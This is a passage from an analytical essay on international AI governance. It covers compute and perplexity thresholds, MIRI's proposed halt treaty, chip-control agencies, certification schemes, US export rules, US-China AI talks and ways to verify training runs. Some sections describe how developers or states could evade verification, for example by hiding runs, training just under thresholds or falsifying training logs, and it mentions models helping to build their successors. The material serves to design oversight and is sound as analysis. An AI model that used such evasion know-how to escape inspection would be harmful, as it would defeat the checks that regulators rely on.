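The proposals and laws that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set the threshold for regulation anywhere from 10²¹ FLOP, in Miotti's draft, to 10²⁶, in an executive order by President Biden that his successor has since revoked. The European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵ to identify models with systemic risk. The highest figure is 100,000 times the lowest, which suggests that nobody has established how compute relates to danger. Defenders of thresholds usually treat them as a first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look, as the conditional treaty does. MIRI's agreement bans everything above its threshold, so it depends on the threshold being set correctly.

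The appropriate compute threshold falls every year as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. After three years, a developer could then achieve with 3.7 × 10²² FLOP what used to take 10²⁴, and 16 unregistered H100s would need 27 days for it instead of two years. A single advance can also cause a sudden drop, as when the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the required compute by a factor of about seven. These improvements are the reason for the research ban. A treaty without one, like the conditional treaty, would have to keep lowering its threshold and would gradually draw in universities and small companies.

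Even the research ban rests on an assumption from August 2025, when Scher and colleagues judged it not obvious that existing models could do much to advance AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* states that AI systems have begun to automate more of the work of building their successors. If the models a treaty permits can invent better training methods, a ban on research by people will miss much of the research. Inspectors would then have to check what models are used for, which MIRI concedes in its draft would be more invasive.

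Developers also use more compute after the first phase of training than they used to. OpenAI's GPT-5 took less compute in that phase than its predecessor, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, and the research organisation Epoch AI reports that the later training, which teaches models to reason, has grown much faster. Experts disagree about whether a threshold should include this later training. MIRI's draft includes it because the draft counts every process that changes a model's weights. The draft does not count the extra compute a company can give a finished model for each answer.

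Models with openly released weights are a harder problem, because no treaty can recall them. People would go on using them under MIRI's draft, which is meant only to prevent large improvements, through its limit of 10²³ FLOP. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a model with a trillion weights at one byte each. The owner of an unregistered cluster could therefore run some of the largest open models as well as train smaller ones. Under the conditional treaty, an institute could order a developer to pause a model still in training, but such an order would not affect copies of a model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

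### Measuring the model instead

In November 2026 OpenAI suggested a measure based on the model itself, an idea its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published on 22 November. In a post on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called on developers to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and to prove their safeguards before crossing each limit. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve.

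Pachocki's measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first phase of training. The tester gives the model a text it has never seen and records the probability p that it assigned to each token that actually came next. The loss is the average of −ln p, and

perplexity = e^loss

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely continuations. Lower values are better. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that the loss of OpenAI's models on the company's unpublished code was about 0.99 (a perplexity of roughly 2.7) at the time of GPT-3.5, and that the models began to solve open problems in mathematics when it reached about 0.76 (roughly 2.1).

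Better pretraining methods lower a model's loss, just as more chips do. A treaty limit on loss would therefore keep up with many of the improvements that make a limit on FLOP obsolete. One commentator quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) preferred loss to compute for this reason.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but objected that loss does not account for reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, for example, both have a loss of about 0.904, but The Rupture Brief reports that they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Kaplan fears that a cap on loss alone would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be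 more dangerous.

Ivanov tried to measure this gap in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. Among open-weight models that reason before they answer, those with the same perplexity still improved about 52 per cent as fast as the best open models overall, with an uncertainty range of 35 to 75 per cent. If the result holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress.

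Loss also has a practical flaw as a treaty limit. Each company measures it on its own private code, so OpenAI's 0.76 can't be compared with the same figure from Anthropic. A secretariat could write a common test and keep it secret, but it would then need to run every developer's unfinished model. A developer could also leave some material out of the first phase of training and train on it later, which would raise the loss without making the final model less capable. Compute is a cruder measure, but an inspector can check it against a count of chips.

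Neither company relies on a single number. Anthropic also publishes how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its compute. It plans to give outside evaluators lasting access to its systems. A treaty could use FLOP to decide which developers must report, and measures like these to decide what happens to those developers.

### The case against a halt

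The simplest objection to MIRI's agreement is that it gives up too much. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it would sacrifice useful technology, cost investors money and end the American lead. The sacrifice has grown since they wrote, because models now solve open mathematical problems. They argue that the risk from AI outweighs these losses, and cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10 per cent or more if AI comes to outperform people at all tasks. Critics can accept that estimate and still reject the treaty if they doubt that it would lower the risk by much or fear that protective actions under it could lead to war.

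Scher and colleagues argue against waiting until the danger is plain before halting development. Developers cannot predict which training run will produce a dangerous ability, they say, and the halt has to come before that run because a dangerous model can do harm once it exists. Each year of delay also adds more chips for inspectors to find. Experience with thresholds supports them on this point, since falling compute requirements make late controls far more intrusive than early ones. But governments that cannot yet see the danger would have to act on a forecast, and Scholefield and colleagues note that people may respond only to evidence of actual harm. Their treaty suits such governments better because it would build up the testers and the reporting first, and require a stop only when somebody has found a reason for one.

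Many researchers at AI companies hope a short pause would be enough because AI itself could work out how to make more powerful systems safe. MIRI's draft calls this an irresponsible gamble because the first systems able to help might not be clever enough to solve the problem, and more capable ones might be unsafe to rely on. The disagreement is largely about how far to trust the work of a system whose aims are uncertain. No treaty can settle that disagreement, but it affects how long a treaty should last. Those who expect AI to help will want a date for reviewing the halt, while MIRI's draft keeps the restrictions in place until both powers agree to lift them.

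Critics also warn that a state that registers chips, approves research and watches scientists will find other uses for those powers. Scher and colleagues grant that governments could abuse them, but consider the present course worse because a company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in charge of it. Only readers who expect superintelligence soon will find this comparison persuasive. Everyone else would see a definite increase in surveillance in response to a speculative danger. The draft suggests safeguards such as narrow legal powers and transparency, but these might offer very little protection in countries without independent courts.

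A few critics, by contrast, think the agreement is too lenient because it leaves the chips in working order. A state that expelled the inspectors from a site with 35,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 20 hours and one of 10²⁶ in less than three months. If governments destroyed the chips and the factories, a cheat might need a decade to rebuild them. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips so that people could keep using existing AI, and they trust that good verification and a readiness to act would stop a cheat in time. For the larger run, other members would have weeks to respond, unless a new method had reduced the compute it required.

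## An international AI agency backed by control of chips

MIRI's draft would ban members from selling AI chips to non-members, mainly to stop anyone from building superintelligence where inspectors have no access. Restricting chip sales could also persuade states to join. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes allowing only states that accept oversight of their frontier AI to buy the most advanced chips. Unlike MIRI, he wants frontier training to continue under supervision.

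Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, describes four institutions. First, each country would regulate its own developers. An International AI Agency would align these national rules and monitor how countries apply them. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would export chips only to countries that the agency had found compliant. Finally, the US government, its allies and the large AI companies would train frontier models in a joint project, since a single training run could cost $10 billion or more within a decade. The plan assumes that better models will keep needing more compute, and Belfield admits that it would be much less attractive if they didn't.

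### From joint tests to inspections

Like the conditional treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues, the national rules would require safety cases, outside testers and reports on how customers use data centres. But a developer would eventually need approval before starting a large training run, and regulators could block a model's release. A government could stop a company that broke the rules from accumulating chips, so Belfield would use control of chips for enforcement at home as well as abroad.

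Like the IAEA, the agency would set standards, monitor compliance and promote the peaceful use of the technology. It would grow in five phases.

1. National AI safety institutes test the newest frontier models. Belfield expected them to do this during 2025.
2. The institutes share data and methods. If they agree on how to test whether a model helps people make biological weapons, and each country adopts the method, they have in effect created an international standard.
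3. Governments use the AI summits to agree on levels of risk and on what a developer must do at each level.
4. The agency checks whether companies keep their commitments. At first it mostly compares what they publish with what they promised. Later it could send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that answered late might be busy with an undeclared training run.
5. Auditors visit the largest data centres and look for signs that somebody has tampered with the monitoring features on the chips.

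The first permanent international staff in this plan would work for the AI summits, meetings of governments and companies that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. Each host government has provided the secretariat for its own summit, so the staff change every time. A permanent secretariat would continue discussions between summits and follow up with companies on their safety promises, such as those sixteen companies made in connection with the 2024 Seoul summit. Belfield places the secretariat in the third phase, but governments could create it first because it needs neither a treaty nor inspectors. It could report that a company had broken a promise but would have no power to act.

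Critics of an "IAEA for AI" object that governments do not agree on how dangerous AI is. Belfield answers that the early tests would supply the evidence governments need. But he thinks an agency without China is more likely than one with it, given the hostility between the United States and China, Chinese anger at the export controls and Western fear of espionage. Such an agency could still set common standards for the United States and its allies, but it would learn nothing directly about China, one of the two leading AI states.

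### The Secure Chips Agreement

Members of the agreement would refuse to export large quantities of state-of-the-art AI chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant. The NPT has a similar rule for nuclear exports. The restriction would not affect phones, cars or ordinary computers. Belfield and his co-authors estimated in earlier work that state-of-the-art AI chips make up about one in 400,000 of all chips. A country found non-compliant could apply again after improving its rules.

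Belfield would begin with a register of chips. Every chip would have an identity number, and sellers would report each change of owner. He thinks reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough at first. In the next phase, each company that handled a chip would be responsible for it until the next owner took over, and auditors would make random checks. Manufacturers would then build controls into the chips themselves. Members would not start refusing chips to countries outside the agency until the last phase.

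One such control checks a chip's location. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question and times the answer. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 2 milliseconds is at most 200 km away. If smugglers had taken it 8,000 km away, the answer would take at least 80 milliseconds. (Belfield mentions a difference of a few microseconds, but it would be thousands of times larger and so easier to measure.) A delayed answer can make a chip seem further away than it is, but not closer.

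Other controls would restrict what the owner can do. A chip might slow down or stop unless it regularly received a new digital certificate, or might start a large training run only after several parties had approved it. Manufacturers could also limit how fast chips exchange data, which makes it harder to combine them for training. US export controls have already used limits on this speed. *Where the Chips Fall*, a history of those controls by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that officials had relied on them too much, because manufacturers could understate the speed or sell chips whose speed the buyer could change later.

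The certificate is the most powerful of these controls and would be the hardest to get governments to accept. A government that bought chips with this feature would give a foreign authority the power to shut down its data centres, so it would have good reason to look for another supplier.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions, checking whether each country has adopted the international standards and whether its regulator can enforce them. It would enter companies only if their government invited it. Member countries would restrict AI-related trade with uncertified countries. The scheme covers only civilian AI. Two of the paper's twelve authors worked for Microsoft, which would need licences under the scheme.

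Three existing bodies serve as models.

| Body | What it audits | What can happen to a country that fails |
|---|---|---|
| International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | How the government supervises airlines, airports and air traffic | Other countries can ban its airlines |
| International Maritime Organization (IMO) | How the government applies shipping rules | Foreign ports can delay, detain or turn away its ships |
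| Financial Action Task Force (FATF) | Laws against money laundering and terrorist financing, and how well the authorities apply them | The FATF puts it on a public "grey" or "black" list, and foreign banks become more cautious |

ICAO cannot ground an aircraft, but the US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether foreign regulators meet ICAO's standards and can bar a country's airlines from the United States if its regulator does not. China recognises foreign pilots' licences only if the issuing country's requirements meet ICAO's minimum. ICAO also helps countries that fall short of its standards. After it audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train officials.

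Trager and colleagues cite the results of ICAO and the FATF. The world had 41 civil aviation accidents in 1944, the year governments founded ICAO, and 23 in 2019, though the number of passengers had grown many thousandfold. Better aircraft and engines must explain much of that drop. The share of countries that comply with the FATF's recommendations rose from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022, but nobody knows how much less money criminals launder as a result.

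This design protects commercial secrets better than Belfield's does. American officials would inspect American developers, and the international staff would see only how well those officials did their work. However, the design depends heavily on honest national regulators. The great powers all want aircraft to arrive safely, but Trager and colleagues concede that those powers' interests diverge on AI.

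### Malaysia applies for a certificate

Malaysia, for example, hosts large data centres but has no frontier developer. To qualify, its parliament would have to create three kinds of licence. A developer would need the first for each model above a compute threshold. Trager and colleagues suggest 10²⁴ FLOP, the level at which MIRI's ban begins. Before training, the developer would submit a description of the data, hardware and training method. Companies that train large models would need a second licence, which they could get only by showing that their systems are secure and that they have followed the rules in the past.

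Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need the remaining kind. Their operators would account for every chip they bought, turn away unlicensed developers and report customers who trained frontier models. An operator with 950 chips would escape these duties, but could still complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month if each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. The suggested hardware threshold therefore looks too high to support the training threshold.

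Malaysia would then need to set up a regulator or ask the international organisation to monitor companies on its behalf. Even if the organisation did the monitoring, Malaysian authorities would impose the penalties. This service would make membership affordable for poorer countries and might make their certificates more credible. Trager and colleagues quote Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, who compared his inspectors to the people who check lifts and doubted that anyone would trust a certificate signed by the building's owner.

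Before granting the certificate, the organisation would read the new laws and check whether they worked in practice, much as the FATF judges countries on eleven outcomes as well as their laws. The organisation would not itself have to examine any Malaysian model.

If Malaysia were certified, its companies could sell AI products in other certified countries. Malaysia would also become eligible for advanced chips, but Trager and colleagues expect exporting states to keep other conditions. A certified country could meet all the organisation's requirements and still not get any chips. Belfield proposes a firmer bargain, in which countries that comply may import the chips.

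If the organisation refused to certify Malaysia, certified countries would block products that contained AI trained there, and chip manufacturers in those countries would stop supplying Malaysia. The chips already in Malaysian data centres would keep working, but foreign customers would probably move to countries with newer chips.

### Where the trade restrictions could fail

Import bans are harder to apply to software than to aircraft, because customs officers cannot tell which model wrote part of a program as easily as airport staff can identify an airline's plane. Trager and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty and hope that export-control methods will develop to address it. The export side of the scheme looks much more practical because chips are physical goods.

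In a stronger version of the plan, a country must write these trade restrictions into its own law before it can get a certificate. Governments often avoid punishing a cheat because each would rather have others bear the losses. Here punishment would be automatic, and governments that wanted to spare the offender would have to act together to change the rules. But if one large market left, its trading partners would face heavy losses if they kept applying the restrictions, and several might leave too.

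World Trade Organization rules would probably allow the restrictions. Governments may limit trade to protect life or their essential security, provided they don't use safety to disguise protectionism. Judges may ask how important the aim is, how much the measure contributes to it, how much it restricts trade and whether a less restrictive one is reasonably available. Trager and colleagues think restrictions based on an agreed international standard would pass these tests. A standard written by chip-exporting countries alone would look more like protectionism.

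### Chip supply and the American rule of November 2026

According to Belfield, the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea dominate the making of advanced AI chips. Many production steps each depend on one to three companies. The United States has the most legal power over the supply because it claims the right to require licenses for advanced chips that foreign factories make with American technology, wherever the buyer is.

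The United States already uses that power without an agency or a safety standard. On 19 November 2026 a new rule extended its export controls to rented computing. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* explains that since 2009 US officials had not treated the sale of cloud computing as an export. So a Chinese company that could not buy a chip could rent the same chip in another country. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* called this the path of least resistance. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to give officials clear authority over such access, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*.

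The November rule restricts remote access to chips by controlling their shipment. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use the chips to provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The requirement applies worldwide and also covers later transfers or changes of use. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence.

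"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), in one data centre or several linked ones. A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 has a TPP of 990 × 16, or about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 of these chips. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second each, they would take 38 days to complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP and more than twelve years to train the trillion-weight model, which needs 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The rule thus allows ordinary business use and modest training runs, but a supplier would need a licence to rent a Chinese developer enough chips at a single site to train a frontier model.

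Exporters now also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, reports that US officials suspect a Singapore company, Megaspeed, of diverting Nvidia chips. The requirement does not apply to companies headquartered in the United States, as long as exporters report the deliveries. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions.

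Malaysia has thus faced pressure without being offered a reward. The exemption depends on where a company has its headquarters, and no similar exemption exists for countries that supervise AI well. A Secure Chips Agreement would have to replace such decisions with a right that Malaysia could earn, and the United States would lose some of its freedom to refuse.

### How long will chips be worth trading for?

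China is already replacing imported chips. TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) gives figures from the market research firm IDC for the first half of 2026. Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in China, 44 per cent fewer than a year earlier. Huawei, the largest Chinese supplier, shipped 572,000, up from somewhat more than 300,000. Alibaba's chip company had 7 per cent of the market and Cambricon 5 per cent. Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, put Nvidia's share before the export controls at about 95 per cent, according to *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026).

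The number of chips a country has does not show how good they are. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, described Nvidia as still dominant in training frontier models, the work that matters most to a monitoring treaty. But Chinese engineers have got round hardware limits before. CSIS notes that they used large numbers of weaker chips, which was inefficient but effective. It also notes that in 2023 Huawei sold a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made in China, although the controls aimed to hold Chinese factories at 14 to 16 nanometres.

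The Chinese government's policy weakens the offer further. By the time President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its advanced H200 chip in China, Beijing was encouraging companies to buy Chinese chips. Chinese companies need official approval even for Nvidia chips that American rules allow, according to China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China's AI Chip Market, Nvidia's Share Falls* (2026). A government that restricts its own companies' purchases of American chips is unlikely to admit inspectors to get more of them. A register built on reports from Belfield's six companies would also miss Huawei's entire output.

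Refusing a country new chips would keep it away from the frontier of AI, but it could still reach abilities that were once at the frontier. Belfield argued in 2024 that chips are hard to stockpile, because each generation soon falls behind and companies must keep buying to stay competitive. That is true for a country that wants to lead, but less so for one that wants a particular dangerous ability. If training methods keep improving at the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, a country with a fixed stock of chips could after three years reach a level that once took 27 times as many.

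The offer will stay valuable to countries such as Malaysia and Brazil as long as nobody else sells comparable chips in quantity. IDC's figures cover only the Chinese market, but once Chinese manufacturers can meet demand at home and export their best chips, a country that fails certification will be able to buy from them instead. Nobody can reliably predict when that will happen. Belfield thought in 2024 that a self-sufficient Chinese supply chain was years if not decades away, but Huawei's growth since then makes an estimate of decades hard to defend.

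He also advised governments not to hurry, because tighter export controls would preserve the option of a Secure Chips Agreement. But the controls give China a strong reason to build its own supply, so the option loses value the longer governments wait. If they want to trade chips for oversight, they should probably make the offer to third countries soon, while those countries still have few alternatives.

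### Would the leaders become permanent?

Opponents of the NPT have long complained that it allows some states a dangerous capability and denies it to others. Belfield expects the same complaint about chips, and names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which buy many advanced chips but had no effective regulation of frontier AI when he wrote. The complaint has already had some effect. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted countries into tiers with different access to chips. American companies and allied governments protested, the Trump administration declined to enforce it, and the November rule formally abolished most of it.

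Belfield replies that critics should compare his agreement with the existing export controls, which have support from both American parties and will probably continue. Those controls offer China no way to regain access through good conduct, while the agreement would. This is a good answer for countries that the controls already hurt, but a poor one for a country that buys chips freely today, because the agreement would add a condition to its purchases.

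Trager and colleagues want the agency's board to include states without frontier developers. They also suggest reserving some seats for the most advanced states of the day, as the IAEA does, so that a country that caught up could gain one. Belfield's joint project would instead be led by the United States with its allies. He ranks it above a private or purely national project on five of seven criteria, including safety and legitimacy, but as the least feasible of the three. Countries outside it would have to accept inspections designed largely by the governments building the most powerful models.

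The agency would also struggle to use chips to discipline the United States, which designs most of them. Belfield thinks US allies have some leverage, since the Netherlands makes essential chipmaking machines and Taiwan makes the chips. He says they might withhold these to secure a place in the joint project, and in principle they could do the same to enforce a treaty. But he doubts that the East Asian allies would risk it, because they rely on the United States to defend them against China.

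## Verification between the United States and China

Control of chips gives the United States leverage over most countries, though less and less over China, and no country has comparable leverage over the United States. The two leading AI states could instead monitor each other directly and let other states join later. The United States and the Soviet Union began inspecting each other's missile sites in 1988, while each still had more than 20,000 nuclear warheads.

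### How the superpowers inspected each other's missiles

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a class of ground-launched missiles, and by June 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 of them. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) and its successor, New START, only limited long-range weapons.

| | INF | START I | New START |
|---|---|---|---|
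| Took effect | June 1988 | December 1994 | February 2011 |
| Limit | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | 1,600 missiles and bombers, 6,000 warheads | 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,550 deployed warheads |
| Inspections | Up to 20 short-notice visits a year, later 15 and then 10 | Twelve kinds | Up to 18 a year |
| Permanent monitors at factory gates | Votkinsk (Russia) and Magna (Utah) | Votkinsk and Promontory (Utah) | None |
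| End | The United States withdrew in August 2019 | Expired in December 2009 | Expired in February 2026 |
| Replacement | None | New START, after 14 months | None |

Each treaty began with an exchange of data. Under the INF Treaty, both sides listed their missiles, launchers and bases and updated the figures every six months. Inspectors checked the initial lists, watched crews destroy the missiles and returned at short notice. After they named a site, the host country had nine hours to take them there.

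The United States monitored the factory at Votkinsk continuously because it assembled the SS-25, a long-range missile that the treaty allowed but whose first stage looked much like that of the banned SS-20. Up to 30 American inspectors lived beside the plant and measured every departing vehicle big enough to carry a missile. They could open eight missile canisters a year, and an X-ray machine showed them enough of the others to tell the two missiles apart. Soviet inspectors did the same job outside a rocket motor plant in Utah.

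Both sides also relied on national technical means, mainly satellites, and promised not to interfere with them. In the treaty's first years, the United States could ask the Soviet Union up to six times a year to open the garage roofs at a base for mobile missiles. The crews had six hours to comply and had to leave the missiles in view of satellites until twelve hours after the request.

New START inspectors had to count the warheads on a missile without learning how they were built. The host removed the nose cone and covered the warheads, and the inspectors counted the covers. AI inspectors would need a similar way to check a system without learning how it was built.

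None of the three treaties had a secretariat. Officials from both governments met in a joint commission to settle technical questions and complaints, and it could decide only what both sides accepted. This arrangement could handle disputes about X-ray machines, but it failed when the United States accused Russia, from 2014, of testing a cruise missile in the banned range. Russia denied it, the inspections had ended on schedule in 2001, and no neutral body could rule on the evidence. When the United States left the treaty, it also complained about China's missiles, which the treaty had never covered.

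New START declined more slowly. The pandemic stopped inspections in March 2020, and they never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. A bilateral system is quick to build because only two governments have to agree, but either of them can end it. No permanent staff then remains to keep the instruments running, as the test-ban organisation's staff has done.

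Other states sometimes joined treaties that the superpowers had started. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine became parties to START I after the Soviet Union broke up. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the NPT to a disarmament conference in Geneva, and most countries eventually signed the resulting treaty.

### From Beijing to Shenzhen

The American and Chinese governments are at a much earlier stage. When President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, he and President Xi Jinping agreed to start an official dialogue on AI. China's foreign ministry announced it, but Washington issued no parallel statement, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. However, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent listed planned talks on "AI protocols" among the visit's three most important achievements, according to *China-US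 launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. The previous official talks were in May 2024. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) called the gap of more than two years remarkable, given the pace of development and the growing number of incidents.

The promised talks took place in September. At a meeting with Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September, Bessent proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents, and the two sides left chip export controls out of the discussion, according to Stanciuc (2026), *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry described a first dialogue on AI as part of that month's trade consultations. Including AI in these consultations gives it a place in an established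 series of meetings, but it also means that a dispute over tariffs could interrupt the AI talks.

During Xi's state visit to Washington later that week, the two governments agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents (Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026)). They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). The White House fact sheet does not define an incident (Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026)). It also uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, because Trump prefers the term.

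In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping them under human control, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that their disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. The two leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

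Neither government has announced a way to check any of this. The promise on military decisions would be especially hard to verify, because a foreign inspector could not tell whether an officer had weighed an attack or had approved the computer's choice in two seconds. An incident channel needs less checking, because a state can act on a warning without first establishing that the sender has reported everything.

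Washington and Moscow began in much the same way. They opened their hotline in 1963 and agreed in 1971 to notify each other of certain nuclear accidents. When they first limited long-range missiles, in 1972, they relied on satellites alone to verify compliance, and inspectors did not arrive until 1988. If Washington and Beijing also take 25 years to get from a hotline to inspections, AI developers will have changed their methods many times by then.

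Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends that the dialogue's next step be limited sharing of information about emerging threats and of methods for testing whether a model can discover new pathogens or evade human control. Institute for Progress wants the dialogue to prepare verification measures as well. It cites a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination. Sharing test methods would also help prepare for verification, because governments that have never compared their tests would have trouble agreeing on what a treaty should verify.

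An unofficial group of American and Chinese security experts worries that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, either government might have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked it, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Data centre inspections would be far too slow to help, so the incident channel would be useful even to governments that never sign a verification agreement.

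### Turning a goal into a claim that someone can check

On 24 November 2026 the Safe AI Forum, which brings together Western and Chinese specialists, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), by twelve authors from the United States, Britain, China and elsewhere. The paper examines how to turn a governance goal into concrete claims that another state can check. It presents verification as a way to give each country more confidence that the other is keeping shared commitments.

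Suppose the two governments want to prevent companies from releasing any model that would help terrorists build a biological weapon. Nobody can check that directly. As an approximation, they could agree that no company may release a model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP until the model has passed an agreed test. An inspector would then need evidence for at least four claims.

1. The state has declared every data centre large enough for such a training run.
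2. The declared data centres have completed no such run that the state failed to report.
3. The company gave each reported model the agreed test and recorded the result honestly.
4. The model that customers use is the one that passed.

The missile negotiators had done something similar. Inspectors at a factory gate could not measure a missile's range, so the negotiators turned the limit on range into lengths and diameters that inspectors could measure with a tape.

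The four claims differ greatly in how hard they are to verify. The fourth requires comparing two known models. The first and second are claims that something does not exist. One authentic training log can prove that a secret run took place, but to show that none did, a state has to account for all its chips at all times. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists this unequal burden of proof among the main challenges of AI verification.

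Each claim also covers only part of the goal. A company could satisfy all four with a dangerous model trained just below the threshold, or improve the model after the test by giving it new software tools. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* gives another checkable claim, that certain chips are only running finished models and not training new ones. Inspectors might confirm this and still miss a finished model that was inventing better training methods for its developer.

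### Inspectors and insiders

Shih and colleagues discuss three complementary approaches to verification. Broadly, oversight-based verification depends on people who examine a developer's work, proof-based verification on technical evidence that a computation took place as declared, and infrastructure-based verification on equipment in and around the data centre.

Oversight needs the least new technology. Inspectors could already count chips, compare serial numbers with a declaration and put seals on machines meant to stay idle. But the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns that a person in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its computations without special tools. The inspectors at Votkinsk had an easier job because they could recognize a missile by its shape.

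Auditors can also read a company's records and interview its staff. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), by the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers, notes that the EU, the United States and China already have rules or initiatives under which developers report on their own systems, but says these reports do not replace outside checks. It also recommends protecting whistleblowers, since an engineer who helped run a secret project knows things that satellite images cannot show.

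A company can hide a training run from inspectors more easily than from the hundreds of people who may work on it. But a Chinese engineer who told American officials about such a run could go to prison for espionage, and an American who told China would face similar charges. For whistleblowing to work, both governments would have to legalize reports to a joint commission and then not punish the people who made them. It would be very hard to verify that no one had been punished, particularly if the project were military. Whistleblowers are therefore more likely to expose a company that deceives its own government than a government that breaks the treaty.

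### Checking a training run by repeating part of it

Proof-based methods would let a developer show that a claim is true without handing over its code, data or weights. According to Lawfare, one party runs an agreed program on its private data, and the other sees only the result but can be certain that the right program ran on the right data.

The simplest version would repeat small parts of a training run. During the run, the developer saves a copy of the weights at regular intervals and records which data it used in between. It also gives the inspectors a digital fingerprint of each file, a short number calculated from the file's entire contents. The fingerprint reveals nothing useful about those contents, but it will no longer match if the developer later alters the file.

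After the run, the inspectors choose some of the intervals at random. In a sealed room that both sides control, trusted computers start from one saved copy, repeat the recorded training and check whether they arrive at the next copy. If the developer has falsified a share f of the intervals and inspectors test n of them, their chance of finding at least one false interval is about

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

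If a developer has falsified 1 per cent of the 10,000 intervals in a run, inspectors who test 300 intervals at random have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one falsified interval. They need only 3 per cent of the original compute to do this. If the developer has falsified 10 per cent of the intervals, 29 tests give the same chance.

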